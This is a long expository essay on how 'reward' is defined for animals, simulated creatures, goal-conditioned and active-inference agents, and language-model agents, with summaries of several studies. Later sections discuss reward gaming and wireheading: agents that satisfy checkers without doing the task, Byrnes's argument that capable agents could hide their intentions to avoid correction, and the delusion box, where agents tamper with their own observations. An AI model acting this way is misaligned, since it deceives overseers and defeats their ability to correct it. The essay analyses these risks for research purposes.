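Brain scans in the second study gave more mixed results. Activity in regions that researchers associate with reward rose when the chosen item fitted the instruction better than the alternatives did, even if it was the item the person liked least. The same regions also responded to how much the person liked the whole set, whatever the instruction. Participants' ratings of how much they liked each set depended on the items, not the task.

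These are responses to options before a choice, so they are closer to value than to reward. Frömer and colleagues acknowledge that they may also partly reflect confidence, because an item that clearly fits the instruction is easy to pick. Even so, activity in a "reward region" isn't enough to show that a person expects something they like.

### Evolved proxies for benefit

Animals can sense *proxies*, detectable features that usually come with a benefit, such as a sweet taste or glucose in the intestine. They cannot sense their own chances of survival and reproduction. Singh and colleagues' simulated agents were in the same position, since they never received their own fitness scores.

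The sugar experiments suggest that mice have several proxies for one benefit, which differ in speed and reliability. The tongue responds while the mouse is still drinking, so the mouse can easily connect the reward with the right bottle, but saccharin can trigger this response falsely. The gut responds later and does not respond to saccharin, though MDG triggers it falsely. Sensors that depend on usable fuel are even harder to trigger falsely, but they can't respond until the body has absorbed the sugar. Delay hinders learning, and Thorndike expected that a delay of 500 seconds would prevent nearly all learning in his cats.

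A slow proxy, such as a signal from the gut, can correct a fast one, such as taste. Tan and colleagues suggest that the gut's signal becomes associated with the taste that preceded it, so the mouse later recognises a good drink by its taste. This would explain why their mice liked the sweetener at first but abandoned it within two days. It may also explain why saccharin does not keep animals working as hard as sugar does. Sheffield and Roby's rats had no sugar to compare with saccharin, and they continued to make some effort for its sweet taste even though it provided no nourishment.

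Evolution can also make a proxy depend on the body's needs, as it apparently did with salt. Robinson and Berridge mention reports of elephants in Kenya that follow the smell of volcanic smoke back to caves where they have found salty rock. People can also adopt new proxies when asked, within the limits of their memory. These proxies may not serve any need. For example, people have worked hard to collect fractal images.

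Inherited proxies can also stop matching the benefit when the environment changes. Tan and colleagues note that the average American ate less than 10 pounds of sugar a year in the 1800s and now eats more than 100. A strong preference for sugar probably served people well when it was scarce. Artificial sweeteners have hardly reduced the craving, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the sweeteners not activating the gut pathway. They propose a new kind that activates both the tongue and the gut. If people resemble the mice that preferred glucose to MDG, even that sweetener would be a weaker reward than sugar.

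## Artificial agents that receive no external reward signal

To find the signal that makes mice prefer glucose, Tan and colleagues had to trace a nerve and silence brain cells. Artificial agents are easier to examine, because anyone with the code can check whether something computes a score for the latest step and passes it to the learning process. When designers claim that an agent works without reward, the code may show any of three things:

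- The reward signal is *absent*. Nothing scores the latest step for a learning process.
- The reward signal is *hidden*. The world sends no score, but part of the agent's own program computes one.
- The reward is *renamed*. The program uses a quantity that its designers call something else, but that does the same job.

### Creatures that inherit their own critic

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could occur "given only natural selection as feedback". Their simulated creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls they could bump into. The creatures could be injured or die, but the world sent them no reward signal.

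Each creature had two small neural networks. The action network turned what the creature sensed into a move, and it changed during the creature's life. The evaluation network turned the same input into a single number, *E*, for how good the situation was. Creatures inherited this network, and it stayed fixed for life. The learning signal was the change in *E* from one step to the next:

*r* = *E*(now) − *E*(one step earlier)

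Suppose *E* is 0.3 when a plant is three squares away and 0.5 when it is two squares away. Stepping towards the plant gives a signal of 0.2, so the creature becomes more likely to make that move in similar situations. Stepping back gives −0.2, which makes the creature less likely to step back in similar situations.

This is the temporal-difference error with a reward of zero and no discounting. Natural selection, rather than reward, corrected the creatures' value estimates over generations. If a creature's evaluation network gave high scores for being near carnivores, the creature would learn to approach them and would probably die before reproducing.

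Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better at producing populations that survived than either was alone. They published no code and few of their settings, so when Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, they had to choose many details themselves. In their version, moving uses 0.3 units of energy, a plant restores up to 100, and a creature needs at least 60 to reproduce. They ran 4,000 trials of each design and stopped any trial that reached 2,000 steps. The table shows how long the populations lasted.

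| Design | Average survival in steps | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2% |

The combination again did best, but it lasted only about 60 steps longer than learning alone. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random. This last result seems to depend on the kind of policy, because when Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of rules, evolution alone lasted 1,013 steps, learning alone 1,149 and both together 1,277.

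Learning alone added about 110 steps compared with fixed networks. This is odd because those creatures didn't inherit their evaluation networks from successful parents, so nothing had selected the networks to evaluate well. The evidence that an inherited evaluation network helps is therefore the smaller gain of 60 steps, not the whole advantage over creatures that didn't learn.

The evaluation network inside each creature computes a reward signal. The action network learns from this signal but can't alter it, so under Sutton and Barto's boundary rule the signal counts as coming from the environment. If *E* accurately tracked a creature's chance of survival, the signal would be positive exactly when something improved that chance, and the signal definition would agree with the estimate version of the outcome definition.

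Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also use "reward" in another sense when they write that the creatures receive "implicit rewards through survival". They represent these rewards as a constant amount for every step a creature stays alive. This amount describes what the researchers want to measure, and the learning rule never uses it.

### Evolution without a learning signal

The creatures that only evolved had no reward signal, since nothing changed their networks during their lives. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) studies much larger populations of this kind, with no explicit rewards or learning objectives. Aaron Walsman, one of the researchers, says in the Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation".

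Many evolutionary programs calculate a fitness score for each candidate and copy the ones with the highest scores. The population could be seen as the learner and offspring as its reward, and in these programs a number does guide the changes. But in a world where creatures reproduce by themselves, no program has to calculate or receive such a number. A researcher can count the offspring afterwards, but the count doesn't affect what happens next.

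*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* explains that some evolutionary programs select organisms using only a minimal criterion, under which an organism is either viable or not. This test is much coarser than a score and doesn't indicate which direction would be an improvement. For example, if an organism needs 60 units of energy, those with 61 and 95 units both pass, and those with 5 and 59 both fail.

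Food can still be a reward for these creatures under the outcome definition if survival is their goal, but it is not obvious that they have a goal. Their networks turn observations into moves, and need not rank being alive above being dead to do so. An observer may find it useful to say that the creatures want to survive. That is enough for them to have a goal in Sutton's sense, but not enough for them to represent that goal themselves.

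### Agents that are given a target state

In *contrastive reinforcement learning*, the designers give the agent an observation of the state they want, such as the parcel on the shelf. The agent then has to learn which actions make that state more likely. For the parcel robot, training would go like this:

1. The robot tries to reach the target and records every state and action, whether or not it succeeds.
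2. The program picks a recorded moment and a state that came later in the same run. It mixes this later state with states from other runs.
3. A scoring network learns to tell which of these states really followed the recorded moment.
4. The policy changes to favour actions with high scores for the target state.

With enough training, the score for taking action *a* in state *s* with target *g* approaches

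score = log [chance of being in *g* later, after *s* and *a* ÷ usual chance of being in *g*]

where "later" gives less weight to more distant times. If the usual chance of finding the parcel on the shelf is 0.02, and pushing the door handle raises it to 0.06, the score for pushing is log 3, or about 1.1. If waiting lowers the chance to 0.01, the score for waiting is log 0.5, or about −0.7.

The contrastive learner can learn from failed runs. If the robot spends 1,000 steps in the corridor without making a delivery, an ordinary learner receives a reward of zero 1,000 times, while the contrastive learner gets many examples of which actions lead to which parts of the corridor, including the way to the door.

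Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, told agents to pursue one difficult target in every trial. Three tasks used a simulated robot arm, and the fourth was a maze. The researchers counted a trial as a success if the agent came close enough to the target at least once.

| Task | Average number of trials before the first success |
|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
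| Move a block from one bin to another | 9,329 |
| Find the way through a spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 15,895 |

Random actions never reached these targets in 600,000 trials of each arm task or 400,000 trials of the maze. By the end of training, the contrastive agents reliably solved the arm tasks with all five random starting points, although different runs found different methods. One agent pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it across, while another picked it up and lowered it gently.

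Agents that did receive rewards rarely reached the target, even when the reward measured partial progress. Agents that practised on a range of easy and hard targets chosen by people also did worse than agents given only the single hard target. Long before the first success, the arm learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up. Liu and colleagues admit they don't know why. The method stopped working well when they replaced its scoring network with one of a more conventional design.

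Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) made the networks much deeper in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*. The next table shows the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that an agent spent near its target in seven of their ten tasks.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes an object, easy version | 308 | 762 |
| Arm picks an object from a bin, hard version | 38 | 219 |
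| Ant-like robot in a large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant-like robot in a longer U-shaped maze | 0.97 | 61 |
| Humanoid without a maze | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid in a large maze | 0.06 | 59 |

With a four-layer network, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target. With 16 layers it walked there upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall in the U-shaped maze. The deep contrastive agents beat every alternative the researchers tried in eight of the ten tasks. One standard reward-based method learned faster at first in the humanoid mazes, but extra depth didn't help such methods. These experiments make it hard to argue that an agent needs a reward signal to learn complicated behaviour, though all were in simulation.

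### Whether a target is a reward in disguise

Liu and colleagues point out that, when states are discrete, their objective is equivalent to a reward of 1 for each step in the target state and 0 for every other step. Wang and colleagues include a reward function in their formal description of the problem. Both teams also calculate a score of 0 or 1 to check whether an agent is near its target.

But the contrastive agents never learn from that score, which only measures how well they do, like the fitness score in Singh and colleagues' simulations. An equivalent reward function doesn't show that an agent receives rewards either. The Markov Reward Theorem guarantees such a function for any goal that meets its five axioms, so finding one shows only that we can describe the agent as a reward maximiser.

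Strictly speaking, the agent receives no reward signal. The training process receives corrections that depend on whether the scoring network matched the right states, and a correct match may involve a state that nobody wants. The designers express their wishes through the target. They can replace it, so the agent isn't limited to one goal, which is the limitation Legg and Hutter objected to in built-in goals.

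A single target state expresses fewer goals than a reward function does, because it doesn't rank the states that fall short of it. Leaving the parcel outside the right room may be better than losing it, but the target state doesn't include this preference.

Such an agent can respond to helpful changes without a reward signal, as the parcel robot does when the door opens. Suppose the door was open in some of the robot's earlier runs. When the wind opens it again, the scoring network gives "roll forward" a high score for reaching the shelf, and the robot goes in. The door's opening is a reward under the estimate version of the outcome definition, but the robot receives no number scoring the step.

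### Preferences over observations

*Active inference* is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed. The agent has a model that predicts its observations, and it acts to make its observations match the model. The model includes *prior preferences*, which are probabilities that the agent assigns to observations. These serve as goals rather than forecasts, so the parcel robot might assign 0.9 to seeing the parcel on the shelf even if most deliveries fail.

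In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) applied active inference to a standard problem in which a car in a valley has to reach a goal up the hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight there, so it first has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. They trained the agent in a controlled version of the world, where it came to expect the movements that lead to the goal. In the normal world, it then acted to fulfil those expectations. They concluded that they didn't need the concepts of reward, value or utility.

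Later versions compare plans by their *expected free energy*, *G*. In its simplest form,

*G*(plan) = −(expected value of log *p*(*o*)) − (expected information gain)

where *o* is an observation that the plan may lead to and *p*(*o*) is the prior preference for it. The information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the state of the world. The agent favours plans with a low *G*, which either lead to preferred observations or reduce its uncertainty.

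Suppose the robot assigns 0.9 to a delivery and 0.1 to no delivery, and has two plans. If it goes straight to the door, it has a 0.7 chance of making the delivery and learns nothing. If it searches first, the chance falls to 0.4, but it will learn which of two equally likely drawers holds the key, and that information has a value of log 2, or about 0.69.

| Plan | Minus the expected log-preference | Information gain | *G* |
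|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the door | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Search first | 1.42 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The robot therefore searches first, although going to the door is more likely to lead to a delivery.

One objection is that a log-preference is just a reward. The logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1 are about −0.11 and −2.30. Adding 2.30 to both and dividing by 2.20 gives 1 for a delivery and 0 for no delivery, the parcel robot's original reward signals. Without information gain, the two agents would rank all plans the same way. A designer can also turn any ordinary set of rewards into preferences by making *p*(*o*) proportional to *e* raised to the power of the reward.

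Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston (2021) argue in *Active Inference: Demystified and Compared* that an active inference agent needs no special reward channel, because a reward is one more observation that the agent may or may not prefer. They also tested agents in a small grid world without rewards and showed that agents given no preferences can learn them from their own observations.

This reply is right that the robot receives no reward signal. The robot compares plans before it acts and doesn't wait for a score of its latest step. But it still has a rule that assigns a number to each observation, much like the heating controller that stored its own table of temperatures and rewards. This rule is a reward function with a new name and location.

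Another defence is that information gain isn't a reward, because it depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on what happens. No reward based only on deliveries would make the robot search first. However, the playroom program's reward for surprise also depended on the program's beliefs. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) survey such methods in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* and describe the usual approach as adding an intrinsic reward to an extrinsic one, with a weight for each. Expected free energy has the same two-part form.

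It has no separate weights to adjust, which its supporters consider an advantage. But the designer still determines how much the agent explores by choosing its preferences. If the robot assigns 0.99 to a delivery instead of 0.9, *G* becomes about 1.39 for going straight to the door and 2.07 for searching first, so the robot no longer searches.

Learned preferences seem not to come from the designer, and they may have little to do with what the designer wants. If a delivery robot came to prefer whatever it observed most often, it could learn to prefer an empty corridor after months of failed deliveries.

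### Seeking states with more options

An agent can also act without a target or preferences over particular observations. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. An agent that seeks empowerment moves to states where it has more control.

The formula uses *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The empowerment of a state *s* is

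empowerment(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′), with *I*(*A*; *S*′) = *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*)

Here *A* is the agent's next action or sequence of actions, and *S*′ is the state it observes afterwards. *H*(*S*′) is the uncertainty about that state, and *H*(*S*′ | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains when we know the actions. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random. If every action has only one possible result, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

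Suppose the parcel robot stands beside the locked door at the end of a long corridor, one square wide. On the other side of the door is a room of three by three squares, and the door is in the middle of one wall. At each step the robot can move one square in any of four directions or stay where it is. With two steps to use, its empowerment depends on its position and the door:

| Situation | Squares it can reach in two steps | Empowerment |
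|---|---|---|
| Beside the door, door locked | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Beside the door, door open | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| In the centre of the room, door open | 10 | 3.32 bits |

When the wind opens the door, the robot's empowerment rises by 1.23 bits, although the calculation doesn't include parcels. If the robot can tell that the door is open, it will go into the room.

Empowerment measures how much control the robot has over where it ends up, not just how many places it can reach. If every command sent the robot to a random neighbouring square, it could still end up in many places, but its empowerment would be zero because its choice of command would make no difference. A less serious fault only reduces empowerment. A robot with only two commands, forward and back, has 1 bit of empowerment if they always work, but about 0.53 bits if each has a 10% chance of doing the opposite.

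Researchers have used empowerment to make a simulated agent balance a pole without telling it that this was the task. However, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of moves considered. With five possible moves per step, there are 25 sequences of two moves but nearly 10 million of ten, so practical systems use approximations.

Whether an empowered agent receives a reward depends on how its designers use the empowerment value. A planner can calculate the empowerment of nearby states and move to the one with the highest value. No learning process receives a score, so there is no reward signal, though empowerment serves the same purpose as a reward function. Other researchers give the empowerment value to a reinforcement learning program as an intrinsic reward after each step. The reward signal is then inside the agent, as in Ackley and Littman's creatures.

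Empowerment is a poor substitute for a particular goal, even though open doors and spare keys usually increase it. Suppose the robot is holding a parcel beside a one-way delivery chute. In one step, it can keep the parcel and end up in any of four squares, or it can post the parcel. These five possible outcomes give it an empowerment of 2.32 bits. After it posts the parcel, only the four squares remain, and its empowerment falls to 2 bits. A robot that maximized only its one-step empowerment would carry the parcel to the chute but never post it.

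## What counts as reward for a language-model agent

Many language-model agents receive a reward signal only during training. A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. It becomes an agent when software runs the commands it writes and gives it the results to read. The reward signal can change the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it writes. Once people are using the agent, the weights usually stay fixed, and the results of its work reach it only as more text.

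Suppose a coding agent has to repair a hotel's booking page, which shows guests the wrong departure date. The page has ten tests.

### One agent in training and in use

During training, the agent edits the code and a checking program runs the tests. Seven of the ten pass, so the checker returns 0.7. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) also scores coding tasks by pass rate. It treats a whole program as a single action, so the score applies to the agent's latest step.

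The training software then uses the 0.7 to adjust the weights. GRPO, a widely used method, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. If four attempts score 0.7, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.3, the average is 0.6. The method makes the first and third attempts more likely, the third most of all, and the other two less likely. The model doesn't have to read the scores, because they go to the software that adjusts the weights. This satisfies the signal definition, which requires only that the learning process receives the number.

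Later the hotel's owner gives the trained agent the same job. The agent edits the code, runs the tests and reads "3 tests failed", but its weights don't change. It keeps editing the code until the page works, which the owner may or may not notice.

The table takes the goal to be a page that shows the right dates.

| What happens | Reward under the signal definition? | Reward under the outcome definition? |
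|---|---|---|
| Training: the agent repairs part of the code | No | Yes |
| Training: the checker returns 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Use: the agent reads "3 tests failed" | Only if it learns from this as a score | No, the page hasn't changed |
| Use: the agent repairs the rest of the code | No | Yes |
| Use: the owner clicks "good answer" | Only if it learns from this as a score | No, the benefit came earlier |
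| Later: the developer trains a new model on such clicks | Yes, for the new model | No |

Under the estimate version, the test report can itself be a reward. A report of three failures raises the agent's estimate of success if the agent expected eight, but lowers that estimate if the agent expected none.

The entries that begin with "only if" depend on what counts as a learning process. Silver and Sutton define a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error. They allow it to adapt by any means, including through feedback in the model's *context*, the text it is currently processing. By that standard, a model with fixed weights could still learn from a reward signal during a conversation, though whether models actually do so has to be tested by experiment.

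### How a checker scores the world

Tests can check the programs an agent writes, but agents also do office work and answer customers. Two benchmarks from 2024 extended automatic checking to these tasks. OSWorld gives an agent a working desktop inside a virtual machine and a job such as correcting a spreadsheet. One script puts the computer into a known starting state. When the agent has finished, another script fetches the relevant file or setting and compares it with the expected result.

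In tau-bench, the agent serves a customer, played by another language model, and can change a company's database. A checker compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced, and searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed. If a customer wants to exchange a blue lamp for a white one, an agent that makes the exchange and gives the right refund scores 1. If the agent also cancels the customer's other order by mistake, it scores 0 because the final database no longer matches the correct one.

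These checkers turn the achievement version of the outcome definition into a reward signal, because the score depends on the final state. Finding the customer's record makes success more likely but adds nothing to the score by itself. The score also covers only what the checker inspects. The database ends up the same whether the customer is happy or sat through an hour of rude replies to get the lamp, and an agent can sometimes satisfy a checker without doing the task.

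*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026) surveys environments used for reinforcement learning. It separates the environment, which consists of the states, the actions and the rules for moving between states, from the task, which adds a reward function, a starting point, a discount factor and an end. One shop database can therefore support any number of tasks. Under this distinction, an environment has no rewards until someone sets a task. The survey also describes a shift from frequent, hand-written rewards to sparse ones, such as a single score at the end, and to scores from models of human preferences.

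Recent checkers for coding agents can test a product much as a user would. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for building websites, tests the finished site through a browser. It runs the tests for each new task together with those for all earlier tasks, so an agent that adds a feature but breaks an old one fails. After a failed first attempt, the software gives the agent a report, removing repeated messages and irrelevant detail and cutting the rest to 3,000 characters. The report typically has 5 to 15 lines per failed test, including the expected and actual values. The same check thus produces both a verdict that could be used to train a model and a report that can help an agent whose weights are fixed.

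Many jobs still have no checker. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, give the example of an online form that seems to have gone through, but the agent gets no feedback on whether each entry was right. Developers can look for other signals in the world or try to train the agent without a reward.

### Grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton favour the first course. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a chapter for an MIT Press book, they object that people often score a language model's answer before anyone has acted on it. For instance, an expert might judge a cake recipe by reading it. Such scores can't reward a good idea that the expert fails to appreciate. A *grounded reward* measures what happens after someone acts on the answer. It can still come from a person, such as someone who bakes the cake and reports how it tastes.

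Many quantities in the world could serve as reward, including exam results, energy consumption, profits and carbon dioxide levels. No single one would suit an assistant that has to pursue many goals, so Silver and Sutton propose a learned reward function. A neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input, then selects and combines signals to fit the user's goal. For "help me learn Spanish" it might return the user's exam results, while for "improve my fitness" it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps.

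Suppose the fitness function initially gives one point for each beat per minute that the user's resting heart rate drops and one point for each extra hour of sleep a night. The agent recommends running at dawn. The user's heart rate drops from 70 to 67, but they sleep an hour less, so the reward is 3 − 1 = 2. The user then complains of exhaustion, and the system raises the weight on sleep from 1 to 4. The same result would now give a reward of 3 − 4 = −1, so the agent has a reason to suggest running in the evening.

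Learning happens at two levels here. The agent learns to increase its reward, while the reward function is adjusted to increase the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton compare the lower level to an intrinsic reward function that serves a larger objective, citing Chentanez, Barto and Singh. This two-level setup also resembles Sorg, Singh and Lewis's experiments, where an agent pursued one reward function so that it would score well on another.

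This proposal combines the two definitions, because the agent learns from a number meant to track changes that help with somebody's goal. The definitions still differ on helpful changes that aren't measured. If the running also cures the user's back pain and neither a sensor nor the user reports it, the cure is a reward only under the outcome definition.

Steven Byrnes published a long criticism of the proposal in 2025. It concerns future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning and can plan far ahead, not today's language models. Byrnes argues that such an agent would find harmful ways to raise any of the proposed signals. An agent with the fitness reward, for example, might force the user to exercise without end. Letting a network choose among a hundred signals doesn't help if every combination has this fault. A penalty for human distress has a similar problem,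 since an agent could prevent the signs of distress without addressing its causes.

Byrnes describes a second problem that would remain even if the reward function were right. When an agent considers a plan it has never tried, it relies on its learned estimate of value, because the reward function can score only what has already happened. For example, many people refuse addictive drugs that their brains would reward strongly. An agent's estimates could likewise lead it away from what its designers reward, and for some plans a correction afterwards would come too late.

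Silver and Sutton's chapter gives a partial reply. They expect people to correct a bad reward function step by step, as a manager changes a target once employees start to game it. In their example, a paperclip-making agent's reward function changes in response to signs of human concern, long before the agent has used up the Earth's resources. They admit that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. Byrnes accepts that such correction works now and will for a while. But a sufficiently capable agent could foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions.

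Another reply is that companies will have to solve the problem anyway, because customers won't pay for agents that cheat. But that gives companies a reason to remove the faults that customers notice, which are not the ones that worry Byrnes most. His claim that every available reward function is dangerous rests on examples, though, and he thinks a safe one probably exists. The examples do show that user satisfaction is also a signal that can differ from actual benefit, since a user can be satisfied with a fitness plan that is doing harm.

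### Learning from consequences without a score

Zhang and colleagues took the other course and trained agents without rewards. Their method, *early experience*, starts from demonstrations, which are records of an expert's action in each situation. Ordinary imitation training teaches a model to copy these actions, but the model never finds out what would have happened if it had done something else. Early experience fills this gap:

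1. At each point in a demonstration, the model proposes several other actions.
2. The software carries out each one and records the result, such as an error message or a new web page.
3. The model trains on these results as well as on the expert's actions.

The researchers tried two versions of the third step. In the first, the model learns to predict the result of each action and then trains on the demonstrations as usual. In the second, it compares the results, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and then trains to produce both the explanation and the action. In an online shop, for example, it might explain that a $30 red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 limit, while the expert's choice, a $15 blue shirt, is within it.

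The table gives success rates for a model with 8 billion weights on five of the eight benchmarks.

| Task | Imitation only | Predicting results | Explaining the expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Planning trips (TravelPlanner) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Science experiments in text (ScienceWorld) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Customer service (tau-bench) | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
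| Using websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both versions beat imitation on all eight benchmarks and with all three models in the main comparison, though sometimes by less than one point. In the shop, early experience with an eighth of the demonstrations did better than imitation with all of them. The gains also appeared in unfamiliar conditions. In one such test of household tasks, imitation reached 63.3% and predicting results reached 78.1%.

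The consequences of the alternatives seem to matter more than the extra writing. When the model explained the expert's choices without seeing those consequences and then trained on its explanations, its success in the shop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such explanations can contain invented facts.

These experiments have no reward signal. A model trained to predict results treats an error message and a completed purchase the same way, as text to predict, and nothing scores the action that led to either. People still guide the learning, as they do with agents that learn to reach a target state, but here they do so through the expert's choices. The second version assumes that the expert was right. The contrast with the expert became less useful when the model proposed many alternatives, because some of them also led to success.

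A helpful change in the shop, such as putting the right shirt in the basket, therefore counts as a reward under the outcome definition, even though it is never turned into a number. Numerical rewards were still useful afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues continued training with GRPO on three benchmarks with working checkers, the agents that had early experience finished ahead of those trained only by imitation.

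### Whether a model learns from a score it reads

The hotel's agent has already finished its training by the time it reads "3 tests failed". Researchers can test whether such a report works as a reward signal by writing scores into a model's context and seeing whether its answers improve.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, found that language models can learn from rewards in their prompts. One test was the Game of 24, in which a player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, had 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. After each attempt, the same model, with a different prompt, scored every step from 0 to 3 for how likely it was that the remaining numbers could make 24. The next prompt contained the earlier attempts, with each score after the word "Reward".

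With this method the model solved 90% of the problems at least once. Picking the best of many independent attempts solved 49%, even with a perfect checker, and asking the model to criticise its own answers in words solved 47%. Performance dropped without the rewards, so the repeated attempts alone don't explain the result.

Kwon and colleagues ran a harder test of the idea by giving models false scores. In their *flipped* condition, they reversed the scores so that the best earlier attempt had the lowest. A model learning from reward should have got worse. But on two coding benchmarks and one set of simulated science tasks, a model with 9 billion weights still did much better than it did with no earlier attempts to read, and only slightly worse than with true scores. Random scores, or none, worked about as well as true ones.

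They then gave six models fixed sets of earlier attempts at coding problems and changed only the scores. True scores beat both flipped and random ones in just 14 of the 360 pairings of a model with a problem. In another 133, the model improved, but true scores didn't beat both alternatives. In the remaining 213, it didn't improve. This count is a rough measure, because the 133 include any problem that a model solved equally well under all three conditions. The next table gives clearer evidence by showing how often the 9-billion-weight model copied its own worst earlier attempt.

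| What the model read | Answers that repeated the worst attempt |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% |
| Earlier attempts without scores | 3.1% |
| Earlier attempts with true scores | 2.5% |
| The same, but with the worst attempt marked as the best | 3.0% |

The true score moved the repetition rate in the right direction, from 3.1% to 2.5%. But the model was still more likely to repeat a failure after reading about it than if it had never read about it, whereas in training, a below-average score makes an attempt less likely. An attempt's position in the list mattered more than its score. Moving the best attempt to the end raised its repetition rate from 3.0% to 13.2%.

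The two teams used different models and shared only one benchmark, ScienceWorld, which may explain part of the disagreement. Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-range models and note that very large ones could behave differently. The Game of 24 scores were also more informative than a pass rate, which covers a whole program, because they showed which step had gone wrong. Song and colleagues didn't try flipped scores, so their gains don't show how closely the model followed the true values. For the models that Kwon and colleagues tested, a score in the context is at most a weak reward signal.

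### Feedback in words

A test report usually contains more than a score. If it includes "expected 14 March, got 15 March", the agent can find the mistake without treating the report as a reward. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After a wrong answer, the models either read only that it was wrong or got detailed advice from a second model that knew the solution. On a set of competition maths problems, one Llama model reached about 47% with the verdict alone and 73% with the advice. Most of that difference must come from information about the error, because both kinds of feedback gave the same verdict.

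All the models levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by following every correct piece of advice. On the competition problems, the best of them remained 15 to 25 points short. The models date from early 2025, but *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that later flagship models also struggled to use corrections on hard reasoning problems.

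An agent can also improve over several attempts just because it gets more tries. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compared feedback with retrying unguided, using thirteen models as both students and teachers. Feedback that a model wrote for itself helped little more than unguided retries, while feedback from the best outside teachers helped considerably more. Results depended more on the student's ability to use feedback than on which model was the teacher.

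Training can improve that ability. The study of flagship models turned single questions into lessons in which a teacher knew things that the student didn't. In conversations with feedback, a small model trained on these lessons nearly matched a model about ten times its size. Lessons in maths also made models better at using corrections in coding, puzzles and mazes. This training changes the weights so that text the agent reads later has more effect, even though the weights are fixed by then.

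Evidence on whether coding agents use feedback is mixed. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) found that commercial agents changed their code after running it in only 49.2% of cases. Leaving the code unchanged isn't always a failure to learn, since many first repairs were already correct. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. The successful agents made better use of these signals, while the failed ones often kept repairing the wrong problem.

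The report an agent reads may also be wrong about the world. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to software in stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Of the 713 such stages that ended with all the agent's own tests passing, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests. If the hotel's agent wrote faulty tests, "all tests passed" would raise its estimate of success and so count as a reward under the estimate version, even though guests still saw the wrong departure date.

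## What agents do when the signal and the goal come apart

If the parcel robot could make its sensor register a parcel that wasn't there, it could collect points without delivering anything. A robot that maximised reward would have a reason to do this under the signal definition. It seems to have none under the outcome definition, but that depends on how its designers write down the goal.

### The delusion box

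In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, a device that sits between an agent and the world and can change everything the agent observes. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent receives the result. At first the box changes nothing. For the parcel robot, the box could be a screen in front of the camera that can show any picture, including one of a parcel on the shelf.

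They considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The sum of its reward signals | Yes | The signal is part of its input, so the box can set it to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, as judged by its observations | Yes | The box can supply the right observations sooner than the world can |
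| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | A simple sequence from the box is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds that its observations rule out | Not consistently | Its own program teaches it nothing about the world |

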